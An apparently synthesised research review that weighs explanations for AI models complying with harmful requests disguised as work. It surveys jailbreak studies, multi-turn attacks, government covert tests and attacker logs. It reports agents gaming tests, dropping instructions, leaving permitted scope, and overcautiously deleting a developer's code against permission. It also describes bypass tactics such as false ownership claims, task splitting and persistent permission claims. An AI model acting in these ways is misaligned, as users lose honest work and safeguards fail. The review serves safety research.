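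Their evidence on reward hacking comes from *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), which searched 16,586 public problem reports about coding models and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary use. In 122 of these (22.3%), the agent satisfied a measure instead of solving the problem. For example, one agent that was supposed to fix data-type mismatch errors turned off the code that caused them. In 244 of the 547 (44.6%), the agent dropped an explicit instruction, such as not to change existing code, while pursuing the main task.

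This support is indirect. People file reports when something goes wrong, so the counts don't show how often agents behave this way. Al Hasan and Biswas also warn that labels such as "deception" describe what an agent wrote, not what it intended. When they examined 15 incidents more closely, they traced 9 to the model and 6 to the software around it.

More importantly, these failures happened during harmless work. An agent that ignores a user's instruction to finish a task might still follow its refusal training. In 15 of the 547 incidents, the agent was too cautious. One deleted a developer's code for blocking offensive usernames because the code contained a list of offensive words, even though the developer had denied it permission. Safety training can evidently override the task during coding work, at least when the offensive words are visible in the code.

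A better test varies whether the agent can finish the task honestly. The AI security company Gray Swan did this with a model called Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In a hacking exercise with a permitted scope, Beam left that scope in 0 of 5 attempts when it could succeed inside it, and in 4 of 5 when it could not. If the two versions of the exercise were equivalent, a difference this large would still occur by chance about one time in 20. Beam didn't take every shortcut, though. When an insecure fix would pass the tests, Beam adopted it in only 6 of 44 attempts.

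*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) cites ImpossibleBench, a larger test made up of coding tasks that no one can complete honestly. Leading models cheated on them up to 76% of the time, and stronger models generally cheated more. But poor work can also score well without cheating. *SpecBench* (2026), which compares coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests, found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed when combined.

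### Safety training may cover conversation best

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which predates today's coding agents, proposed two reasons why safety training failed to stop jailbreaks on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

They called one of them mismatched generalization. A model learns from an enormous range of text before its developers teach it to refuse, using examples that cover a much smaller range. It can therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

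The other is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, as well as to be safe, and a request can make these aims conflict. Kumar and Maple's explanation is a version of this, in which finishing the job competes with safety.

Attacks based on these two ideas worked on all 32 requests in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. Some stopped working when the researchers removed the feature meant to cause the conflict, which is decent evidence for the explanation. Wei and colleagues also predicted that making models larger would not solve either problem, because the conflict comes from the training goals and a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to miss. The models they tested are long out of date, but the July result is compatible with that prediction.

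For agents, mismatched generalization would mean that most of their training in refusing requests came from chat. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that training with human feedback mainly shapes what a model writes to the user and does not directly control which tools it uses.

Two other 2026 studies measured the gap. In one, *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tools for work in regulated fields such as finance and law. All six sometimes used a tool in a forbidden way but still refused the request in their final reply. This happened 219 times even when the models had instructions to check that each action was authorised.

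Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared matched requests with and without tools on five open models. They counted only the requests that a model had refused in chat:

transfer failure = requests refused in chat but unsafe with tools / all requests refused in chat

The rate ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B, which had refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat. The 10% makes Command R look safer than it was, because it used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

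These results make the July baselines harder to explain. Gupta and colleagues needed only one step to get unsafe behaviour, whereas the July models refused 99% of the single code edits. One possible reason is that Anthropic and Google have trained their models on such requests. The July task also required the model to write out the harmful text itself, which is close to what a chat model learns to refuse. In Gupta and colleagues' test, the model only had to fill in the details of a command, such as an order to transfer money.

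A reminder about safety cut the transfer failure rate from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, though only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. It shouldn't have helped much if safety training hadn't carried over to tool use at all. These models had apparently learned something that applied to tools, but it often had no effect without a reminder.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) rejects extending refusal training to agents. It argues that whether an action is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, which the model can't see in the text, so more refusal training would make agents less capable without making them safer. This objection is reasonable when the agent is moving money or deleting records. It doesn't fit the July study well, because a guide to smuggling cash is harmful whoever authorised it and wherever the model writes it.

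### Innocent reasons that nobody gave

A model might also comply because it misunderstands the purpose of a request. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025), of Brown University, found that some reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, come up with an innocent reason for the request themselves. These models had ordinary safety training before developers trained them further on subjects such as mathematics or code.

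Yong and Bach gave the models 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. The original models fulfilled fewer than 5%, but the reasoning versions fulfilled between 60% and 95%. In many chains of thought, the model assumed that the user was curious, doing research or writing fiction, with no basis in the request. The researchers call this self-jailbreaking. It occurred in 20% to 60% of the cases where the model fulfilled the request, depending on the model, so many of those cases must have some other cause.

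The models could still identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its chain of thought. When the researchers asked whether each request was safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

To find out whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach went back to 102 cases and had the model rewrite the sentence that contained the excuse. They then compared the effect of each sentence on two measures of activity inside the model:

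| Sentence in the chain of thought | Change in tendency to comply | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten, without it | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Strengthening the signal for harm after the excuse also brought refusals back. This is stronger causal evidence than most studies in this area provide, though it comes mainly from one 7-billion-parameter model.

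Yong and Bach repaired that model by retraining it with only 50 examples of reasoning about safety mixed into its 1,000 science and mathematics examples. It then refused more than 95% of the requests in the safety tests and reasoned as well as before. In about 37% of its safe answers, the chain of thought still contained an excuse, but the model did not go on to comply. The researchers also measured a lower general tendency to comply. The training seems to have made the model firmer without making it much better at judging what a request is for.

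The July models refused in chat, so they can't have had this weakness in the same form. But a programming job gives the model a purpose, so the model doesn't have to invent one. If an invented reason is sometimes enough, one that the user supplies may well work better. Kumar and Maple report nothing about the models' chains of thought that would help to check this guess.

### Detecting harm without refusing

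How can a model comply with a request that it classifies as harmful? Some researchers have looked for the answer inside models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Researchers collect these lists for harmful and harmless requests and subtract one average from the other:

harm direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

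The further a new request lies along this direction, the more strongly the model represents it as harmful. To test whether the direction affects the answer, researchers can add it to the numbers while the model is working, which they call steering. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes such a direction for refusal. In a test with 100 harmless instructions, adding it led models to refuse harmless requests.

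Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined models' internal activations at two points in the input. At the last word of the user's request, harmful requests tended to group together whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the very end of the input, after the markers that close the request, requests grouped by whether the model refused. A harmful request that the model accepted therefore tended to group with other harmful requests at the first point and with harmless accepted requests at the second.

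Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering the models along the harm direction changed the answer from no to yes. The answer usually stayed no when they steered along the refusal direction, even though such steering does make models refuse. They conclude that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal mostly intact. On Qwen2, a classifier based on the harm signal got 75% of persuasion jailbreaks right, compared with 17.8% for a separate safety model.

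In a long job, the harm signal might fade as the session goes on, or it might stay strong and have no effect. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studied three small open models during jailbreaks spread over several messages. The harm signal became clearer as the conversation went on, and it was clearest when the model had the whole history. It was only weakly aligned with the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. However, the signal may have become clearer because later messages were more openly harmful, and the researchers didn't use steering to test for a cause.

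An earlier study by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which Husieva and Alvarez describe, suggests the opposite. As the conversation went on, the activity behind Llama 3 8B's final answer drifted towards the pattern for harmless content. That study covered only five handmade attacks on one model. It also measured the activity behind the answer, whereas Husieva and Alvarez measured it for the user's messages. Both findings could be right if a model can process a request as harmful and its own answer as ordinary text.

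The evidence closest to a work setting comes from Gupta and colleagues, who measured the refusal signal when their models had tools. It was weaker than in chat in four of the five models. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe actions, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. (AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random unsafe case above a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

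They then restored the signal to its level in chat. This stopped 90% of Gemma's unsafe actions, but only 34% of Command R's, 24% of Qwen's, 20% of Mistral's and 13% of Llama's. In most of these cases the model took no action, rather than a safer one. A weakened refusal signal therefore explains some of the failures, but not most of them in four of the five models. The requests with tools were also worded differently from the ones in chat, which may be part of the reason the signal fell.

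Gupta and colleagues' results also suggest that harm and refusal are less clearly separate. They compared the direction for harmful requests with the direction for refused ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and got values from 0.69 to 0.86. They may disagree with Zhao and colleagues because the two teams took readings at different points. Gupta and colleagues took theirs just before the model answers, where Zhao and colleagues had found that refusal dominates.

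*HARC* (2026) suggests depth matters too. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for harm and refusal are closely linked in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. But Gupta and colleagues took their readings from fairly late layers, so depth alone doesn't resolve the disagreement.

Retraining experiments give some further support. According to *HARC*, training that ties the two directions together makes models safer without reducing their general abilities. Earlier studies had found that refusal depends heavily on a few thousand of a model's neurons, so Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, retrained four models to make refusal rely on more of the network. The success rate of some attacks fell by up to 90%, and the models also resisted many ordinary jailbreaks that the training had not covered. It is not yet known whether the improvement would last through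 a long programming job.

A gap in safety training could also explain why a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues this for languages with little training data, where models recognise the harm but fail to act on it. Pressure to finish a task could have the same effect. Cartagena and Teixeira mention a benchmark in which models under pressure to meet performance targets recognised their own actions as unethical in up to 93.5% of cases.

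Almost all the internal measurements come from open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, because outsiders can't measure the internals of Claude or Gemini. The July models may work differently.

### Why a single code edit changed nothing

The July baselines rule out the simplest version of the training explanation. If the models had learned to refuse only in the chat format, they should have complied more often when the request was in a file or a code edit. Even a rise from 1% to 3% would have meant about 16 more successes in each condition, and there were none. A narrower version is still possible, in which safety training covers short requests in most formats but not long sessions.

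The completion explanation predicts the result only if the pressure to finish builds up over a job, because a code edit is also a task that a refusal leaves undone. Kumar and Maple answer that a one-step edit still resembles a direct harmful request, so the model refuses as usual. That's plausible, but it explains the refusal by how easy the harm is to recognise, which is equally consistent with the view that the models misjudged the purpose.

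If the models complied because they mistook the purpose of the request, the code edit should have failed unless it gave a convincing reason for the material. Some refusals mentioned harm, so whatever reason the edit gave did not convince the models in those cases. It is hard to say more while the prompts are secret.

The split between detecting harm and refusing explains how a model can comply with a request that it registers as harmful, but one of the other explanations is needed to account for what triggers the compliance. The split alone therefore gives no basis for a prediction about the code edit.

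These causes may well work together. A long job can give a harmful request a purpose and mean that refusing leaves the work unfinished, in a setting where the model has had little training in refusing. The explanation about finishing the job has the most direct experimental support, but that evidence is thin and comes from Beam's ten attempts at the hacking exercise.

### An experiment to tell them apart

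Varying the job's length and stated purpose would help, but would not show whether the models complied in order to finish the job. To test that, testers could run two altered versions of the same long job. In one, the model could finish without the harmful material, as in Gray Swan's exercise. In the other, it would still need the material to finish, but the job would give no innocent purpose for it. Testers would also pause a copy of each session just before the harmful answer and ask the model whether the material could cause harm.

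| Explanation | Job can be finished without the material | Job gives no innocent purpose | Answer in the paused copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is trying to finish | Refusals return | Model still complies | Harmful |
| Safety training missed long jobs | Model still complies | Model still complies | Could be either |
| Model misjudges the purpose | Model still complies | Refusals return | Harmless in this context |

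If the paused copy answered "harmful" and the original session went on to comply, that would be evidence that detecting harm and refusing are separate in these models too. If refusals returned in both altered versions, compliance probably required both the pressure to finish and the purpose.

Retraining the models would be less informative, because a few examples of refusal during long jobs could fix the problem even if a gap in training hadn't caused it. Yong and Bach's 50 examples worked on models that had been inventing excuses, apparently by making them less compliant in general.

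*AgentBoundary* (2026) is a precedent for testing agents on altered versions of the same task. Its 2,787 task families test whether an agent completes authorised work and blocks hidden harm. No model or agent product in the study was consistently good at both.

Yong and Bach's models almost always gave the right answer when asked directly whether a request was safe, but still complied with most of the same requests. Questioning the paused copy may therefore bring out knowledge that played no part in the model's behaviour. Anthropic and Google could avoid this problem by measuring the harm signal inside their own models while the job is running.

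## Do other tests find the same weakness?

Several other teams have got AI models to help with things the models would normally refuse, but only some of their results bear on the July finding. A test directly supports Kumar and Maple if a model refuses a harmful request made plainly but helps when the user presents the same request as part of some work. Tests that rely on a long conversation or on persuasion also show that refusals can fail, but they are weaker evidence that presenting a request as work makes models comply.

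### Earlier comparisons of chatbots and agents

Kumar and Maple cite a 2024 study, led by a different Kumar, in which models that refused harmful requests in chat could still be jailbroken when they operated a web browser for a user. RedCode, one of the sets that Young and Moody reviewed, produced a similar result for programming. Agents accepted unsafe operations more readily when the request was in code than in ordinary language.

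JAWS-Bench, from 2025, is the most similar test to the Copilot study. It compared coding agents given only a prompt with agents given a fuller project workspace, and found that they became more vulnerable as the workspace got fuller. This doesn't quite match the July baselines, where neither a file nor a single code edit made a difference. The companies may have fixed the simpler weakness since then, or the July baselines may have included too little of a project to have an effect.

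AgentHarm, also published in 2025, has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories of harm. The tester gives the agent each task in a single instruction. Handwritten checks then measure how much of the task the agent carried out, including whether it used the right tools in the right order. AgentHarm gave later researchers a common set of tasks, but it doesn't compare agents with chatbots.

The gap has persisted in newer models, as the tests by Gupta and colleagues and by Cartagena and Teixeira show.

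### A harmful goal spread over several requests

AgentHarm uses single instructions, so it doesn't simulate how a determined user would behave after a refusal. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) does this with an automated tester called STING, which was built mainly at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. STING plays a user with a harmless-looking persona who pursues a harmful goal through several smaller requests and adapts to the agent's replies.

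The team tested five models on 44 AgentHarm tasks, each worded four ways. STING could try up to ten plans for each of the 176 prompts, with up to ten messages per plan. For comparison, the researchers also gave the agents AgentHarm's original single instructions and tried X-Teaming, an earlier multi-message attack designed for chatbots. The scores below are AgentHarm scores, which run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for partly completed tasks.

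| Model | Single instruction | X-Teaming, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 27.0 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 15.1 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 13.8 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 5.0 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

With ten plans, the score roughly doubled for Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rose by 40% for GPT-5.1 and by 11% for Gemini 3 Flash, though the Gemini increase was small enough to be chance. Tarun said in an EPFL article, *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, that the team had expected an increase, but not one this large.

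The comparison slightly favors STING. For each prompt, Talokar and colleagues kept the best score from all the plans they tried, while the single instruction had no alternatives to choose from. Some of the increase may therefore come from having more chances rather than from spreading the goal over several requests. But going from five plans to ten added only about 3 to 5 points, so extra chances probably don't explain the doubling.

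X-Teaming also used several messages and up to five plans, yet it scored lower than the single instruction on every model. A longer exchange was evidently not enough by itself. However, the score depends heavily on tool use, so an attack designed for chatbots could have drawn out harmful text and still scored low.

The researchers also counted how often STING completed every stage of a plan. Averaged over prompts with and without the names of the agent's tools, this success rate ranged from about 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 85% for Qwen3-Next. Claude's rate was this low even though STING could send it up to 100 messages per prompt. People checked samples of the automatic judgments behind these rates. The judge that decided whether a stage was complete had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.94, much better than most of the judges that Gao tested.

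A success rate doesn't show how much effort an attacker needs, so Talokar and colleagues also measured how early the first success came:

D(s) = share of prompts on which one of the first s plans succeeded

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

RMJD stands for restricted mean jailbreak discovery. Suppose two agents each give in on half the prompts, so attacks on both have a 50% success rate. If one always gives in at the first plan, its RMJD is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If the other gives in only at the tenth, its RMJD is 0.5. An attacker would need far more time to break the second agent, and a company would have far more opportunity to notice. On this measure too, Qwen3-Next was the weakest of the five models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the strongest.

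Changing the language made less difference than the researchers expected. Three of the agents got broadly similar scores in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu, although earlier studies of chatbots had found weaker safeguards in languages with little training data. These agents also did harmless tasks about equally well in all seven languages, so poor performance in the languages with less training data wasn't hiding weaker safeguards.

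Message filters did little to stop STING. On Qwen3-Next in English, a filter trained to detect jailbreaks lowered the score by 3.8%, and OpenAI's moderation service lowered it by 12.5%. A written safety reminder lowered it by 38.9%, but also lowered the score on harmless tasks by 5.7%. Gupta and colleagues had also found that a reminder helped.

STING partly supports the July finding. Its personas give the agent an innocent reason for the requests, sometimes one involving an occupation. But the researchers didn't test the persona separately from the series of smaller requests, so the cause of their results is unclear, as it is for Kumar and Maple's.

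### What Cisco's 8% to 88% refers to

In late July 2026 the press reported that Cisco, the network equipment company, had got past the safeguards on biological weapons in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, the researchers needed at most five turns, gradually steering each conversation towards the subject. The article also gives success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models, which readers could easily take as rates for biological weapons.

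The range of rates reported by The Next Web almost certainly doesn't apply to biological questions alone. The same range, for the same number of models from the same five companies, appears in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report from two months earlier that covers many kinds of harmful request. The Next Web gives no separate rate for the biological questions and doesn't say whether a biologist assessed the answers Cisco obtained. The five-turn result shows that the safeguards could fail on a very serious subject, but not how often they did.

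The broader test has much more data. Conley and Chang analysed 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. They counted an attack as successful if Cisco's evaluation process had recorded that the attacker's objective was met, and they did not check those records again. Here are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Success with single prompts | Success over several turns |
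|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Five Claude models | 2.2–3.6% | 11.2–16.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Chance can't explain a spread this wide. Conley and Chang use the usual approximation for the uncertainty of a success rate p in n attacks:

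95% margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Each model faced about 466 attacks on average, which gives a margin of error between 2 and 5 percentage points. The margin should be somewhat wider, because several attacks came from the same conversation. Therefore, small differences, such as those among the Claude models, mean little, but the gap between Claude and Gemini 3 Pro is real in this test.

The choice of model also mattered far more than the type of attack. Averaged over all the models, the most successful of five attack types, which used role-play or an assumed persona, worked 29.9% of the time, and the least successful worked 20.0%. Within each type, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 90 percentage points apart. A weakness that affects every model to some degree can be several times worse in one than in another, so buyers have good reason to compare models.

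More capable models were not more resistant. GPT-5.4 was about twice as vulnerable to attacks over several turns as its smaller versions, Mini and Nano. A model's settings could matter as much as which company made it, since turning on reasoning halved the attack success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast. Talokar and colleagues also found that reasoning made Qwen3-Next and GPT-5.1 safer, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better at medium effort than at high. Yong and Bach had found the opposite in models retrained on mathematics or code, so the benefit probably depends on how the developer trains a model to reason.

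Amazon's Nova models did better over several turns than with single prompts. This may be partly because the single prompts differed from the conversations in more than length. Many of them already contained some kind of disguise, and Cisco had chosen material that tended to defeat safeguards. The left-hand column therefore doesn't measure how the models handle plain requests like those in the July chat baseline.

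Two of the models Cisco tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also in the July study. Cisco's attacks over several turns succeeded 13.4% of the time on Sonnet 4.6 and 13.5% on Haiku 4.5. In the July study's Copilot programming job, each model fulfilled all 204 requests.

The requests and the definitions of success differed, so these rates are not directly comparable. But some of the differences should have made Cisco's rates higher. Cisco tested the models without the filters of a finished product, and Kumar and Maple had a strict rule for success. Cisco's conversations averaged 4.8 attacks each, so the share of conversations with at least one success could have been higher than 13%, but only about 65% even if every success had come in a different conversation.

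This suggests that a series of messages alone was not enough to produce the July result, but it doesn't show what else was needed. Cisco did not test a programming job.

### Persuasion without a job

Researchers at the Wharton business school and elsewhere tested whether persuasion tactics that work on people also work on AI models. The later of their two papers, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply With Objectionable Requests*, covers GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. According to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, the team held about 126,000 conversations asking for help with things such as making controlled drugs, with or without one of the tactics. They counted a reply as a success if it complied with the request.

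The models complied 35.3% of the time without persuasion and 51.3% with it. The magazine describes this as more than doubling the odds, but the two percentages give a slightly smaller increase. The odds are the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying:

without persuasion: 0.353 / 0.647 ≈ 0.55

with persuasion: 0.513 / 0.487 ≈ 1.05

The ratio is about 1.9. The researchers may have reached a higher figure with a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the AI models or the requests. The chance of compliance rose by 16 percentage points, a figure that is easier to interpret.

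The effect on some requests can be much larger than the average. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 6% of requests for instructions on making a steroid, but with 66% when the researchers changed only their description of who was asking. So for at least some requests, a little invented context in one message can achieve most of what an attacker needs. This is relevant to the open question of whether the July disguise needed so many exchanges.

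In other ways the study is very different from the July one. The models complied with more than a third of the requests when nobody tried to persuade them, compared with 1% in Kumar and Maple's baselines. Many of the Wharton requests must have been borderline, where a small push has the most effect. The persuasion also didn't involve a task for the model to complete.

Knowledge at Wharton reports that the effects were markedly weaker than in the team's first paper, from July 2025, which tested older models. That is some evidence that developers can reduce this weakness. Lennart Meincke, who led the work, doubts that it will ever disappear.

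### Covert tests by US government investigators

Most of these researchers took their requests from fixed sets. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, instead had investigators see what they could get from the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 16 October 2026 and became public on 18 November.

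The investigators asked two platforms for help with a bombing intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced information that GAO judged feasible, each in under 12 hours. The safeguards responded at some point in each test, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got around them with what GAO calls common techniques, which it does not name.

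GAO applied a more practical standard of success than most academic tests. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary that draws on the full report, explains that GAO called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out. The investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an electricity industry expert, and checked whether the suggested materials and locations existed. They did not verify every step because of safety concerns and limited time. They also found mistakes, such as a plan built around an event that was not on the calendar.

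The investigators first tried prepared prompts from government, nonprofit and academic sources, which failed on all four platforms. They succeeded only after they improvised in response to each platform's answers. A company that tested its model with only the prepared prompts would have concluded that the model was safe.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO investigators tested each platform only once and did not reveal which platform produced which result. Four successes in four trials leave the true success rate very uncertain, and nobody can use the results to rank the companies. According to ABC News, all four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

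In a letter to GAO, Anthropic wrote that a determined tester can sometimes obtain harmful content "by misrepresenting the purpose of a request". OpenAI reported in its own letter that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found only three that fell short of its current policy. Brinsa takes this as a sign that answers can each look acceptable and still add up to a plan. That reading is reasonable, but OpenAI may also simply allow much of what GAO collected. GAO says the information was not new, but that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

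The testers posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They may have claimed a professional purpose, but GAO has not disclosed one. The result therefore supports the general point that a model can refuse and later comply, but it does not show that pretending a request is for work causes the change.

Some chatbots help with harmful requests even when they aren't disguised. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes an investigation published in March 2026 by CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The testers posed as 13-year-olds planning violence and collected more than 700 responses. Eight of the ten chatbots gave some help, and Perplexity and Meta AI did so almost every time. If a chatbot helps this readily without a disguise, a successful jailbreak is poor evidence that the disguise mattered. The July chat baseline rules out this problem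 for Kumar and Maple's four models.

### Which results support the July finding

Disguising a harmful request as research resembles disguising it as programming more closely than persuasion does. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) tested the research disguise on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it worked 80.7% of the time on average.

None of these tests repeats the whole July comparison. JAWS-Bench shares its programming setting, while STING includes a comparison with single instructions and uses a persona that makes the requests look innocent. Together with He and Li's result, they make it unlikely that the July finding applies only to one script or to Copilot. They give less reason to expect a success rate near 100% elsewhere, since some models resisted most of the attacks in STING and in Cisco's broader test. The tests don't show whether criminals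 use such disguises, but criminals' own logs can help answer that.

| Test | Pretence of work? | Long conversation or persuasion? | Where models held firm | Support for the July finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser agents, 2024 | None reported | Not the main feature | Plain requests in chat | Indirect: a gap between chat and agents |
| JAWS-Bench, 2025 | Programming setting | Not the main feature | More often with a prompt alone | Direct on the setting, not on the pretence |
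| STING (Talokar and colleagues) | Partly, through a persona | Several adaptive requests | Claude Sonnet 4.5, on about 71% of prompts | Partly direct |
| Cisco's broad test (Conley and Chang) | Assumed roles in some attacks | Several adaptive turns | Nova 2 Lite and the Claude models, against 84–92% of attacks | Indirect |
| Cisco's biological weapons test (The Next Web) | None reported | Up to five turns | None reported | Indirect |
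| Wharton experiments (Knowledge at Wharton) | No | Persuasion | Nearly half of requests, even with persuasion | Indirect |
| Covert tests (GAO) | Not disclosed | Hours of improvised prompts | All four platforms, against prepared prompts | Indirect |
| Teenage personas (IBTimes UK) | No | No | Two of ten chatbots | None |
| Research pretext (He and Li) | Yes | Not the main feature | About 19% of attempts | Direct on the pretence, not on the programming job |

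## Do real attackers disguise their requests as work?

Some real attackers do disguise their requests as work, though mostly more crudely than Kumar and Maple did. The best evidence comes from the attackers' own records of what they typed. AI companies have also published accounts of customers they caught and banned.

### What attackers left in their logs

Coding agents save the user's prompts on the machine where they run. Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, collected these records from people who had used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini for attacks, and published its analysis on 4 August 2026. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios, which interviewed Nick Biasini of Talos for *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

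Cisco Talos concluded that the models' safeguards gave little protection. Usually, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model did the work. The researchers found no elaborate encoding or other technical tricks, and they saw the same pattern across models and products.

Many attackers said they owned the equipment they were targeting. Others described the job as authorised testing, such as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some split the job across several sessions and files. A few saved a general claim of permission where the model would read it in every later session, so they didn't have to persuade it again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* emphasises task splitting, but Talos lists ownership claims as one of the most common methods.

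A bare claim of permission may have been enough for these attackers because a professional tester would also ask to search a server for weaknesses, and the request is legitimate if the claim is true. A claim of ownership wouldn't make a request for a guide to smuggling cash legitimate, which is perhaps why Kumar and Maple needed a whole software project to disguise theirs. The logs support the general idea that a work pretext gets models to help, but they are weaker evidence that hiding unrelated harmful material inside a programming job works.

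The logs also can't show how often pretexts work. Talos doesn't report how many logs it collected or how many requests the models refused, so there is no figure to support "most of the time". The logs come from people careless enough to leave their files exposed, and more careful attackers may use better disguises. Attackers who gave up after one refusal would have left short logs with little to study, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

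Some of the people in the logs may not have been attackers. One set up a project around a real, private bug bounty, with the permitted targets listed, and produced more than 40 findings. Talos judged this to be legitimate research. In other cases, it couldn't tell whether the user had a client or had invented one. Biasini told IT Brew, in *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, that he finds it hard to see how a model can support honest testers while also keeping criminals out.

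### Objections that came late or didn't last

One novice in the logs wanted tools for flooding websites with traffic, and presented the job as a test of home-network protection. The model asked some questions about the target and then wrote the tools. It began to object only later, probably because of the number of devices connecting. These were Android TVs, and the novice appeared to control nearly 2,000 of them. Talos thinks the novice probably had them already, though Infosecurity Magazine writes that the novice "eventually" controlled them, which could suggest that the model helped to capture them.

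The late refusals were a real obstacle, because from then on the novice had to argue with the model for every repair and couldn't make them alone. But the model had already supplied the basic tools. The number of connected devices revealed the purpose, and it became visible only once those tools were running.

In the other case, an experienced bulk mailer with limited programming skill had a model build a system that sent real messages to old addresses to find out which were still in use. The address lists held tens of millions of records.

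When the mailer asked whether this was legal, the model sensibly distinguished between cleaning up a company's own mailing list and writing to strangers. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the subject lines implied that the recipients had accounts. It did not change its answer when the mailer argued about the law. But when the mailer then claimed that the recipients were former users of the service, the model accepted this without checking and dropped its objection.

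The model even explained away evidence against the user's claim. Some of the lists were named after other companies, and the model suggested that these names were just internal labels. The user hadn't said so, and had elsewhere described the lists as separate outside audiences. This resembles the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found, in which a model invents an innocent reason for a harmful request, although here the user supplied the first excuse and the model added another. This is only one conversation, though, and nobody measured what was happening inside the model.

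### How much skill an attacker still needs

The mail system worked badly. The signature that lets email providers verify a sender failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began limiting its messages. The model spent much of its time fixing faults its own earlier changes had caused.

Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined how much AI could deliver. Novices got tools that worked but couldn't improve them, while experts built systems that surprised the researchers. Five more cases show how varied the results were:

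| User | How the user presented the work | Objections from the model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice looking for bug bounties | As bug bounty research | Often asked for proof of permission | Reports that Talos considers likely to be of low value |
| Brazilian Portuguese speaker, junior to intermediate tester | Partly as tests of the user's own site or server | Refused to run one exploit on a live website and to make a fake login form | About 1.9 million passwords tried, with no successful login |
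| Chinese speaker targeting live camera services | As a hacking competition | None described | Access to recordings, but a failed attempt to take over a server |
| French speaker stealing login details | Unknown, because no conversation survived | Unknown | Data from 54 systems |
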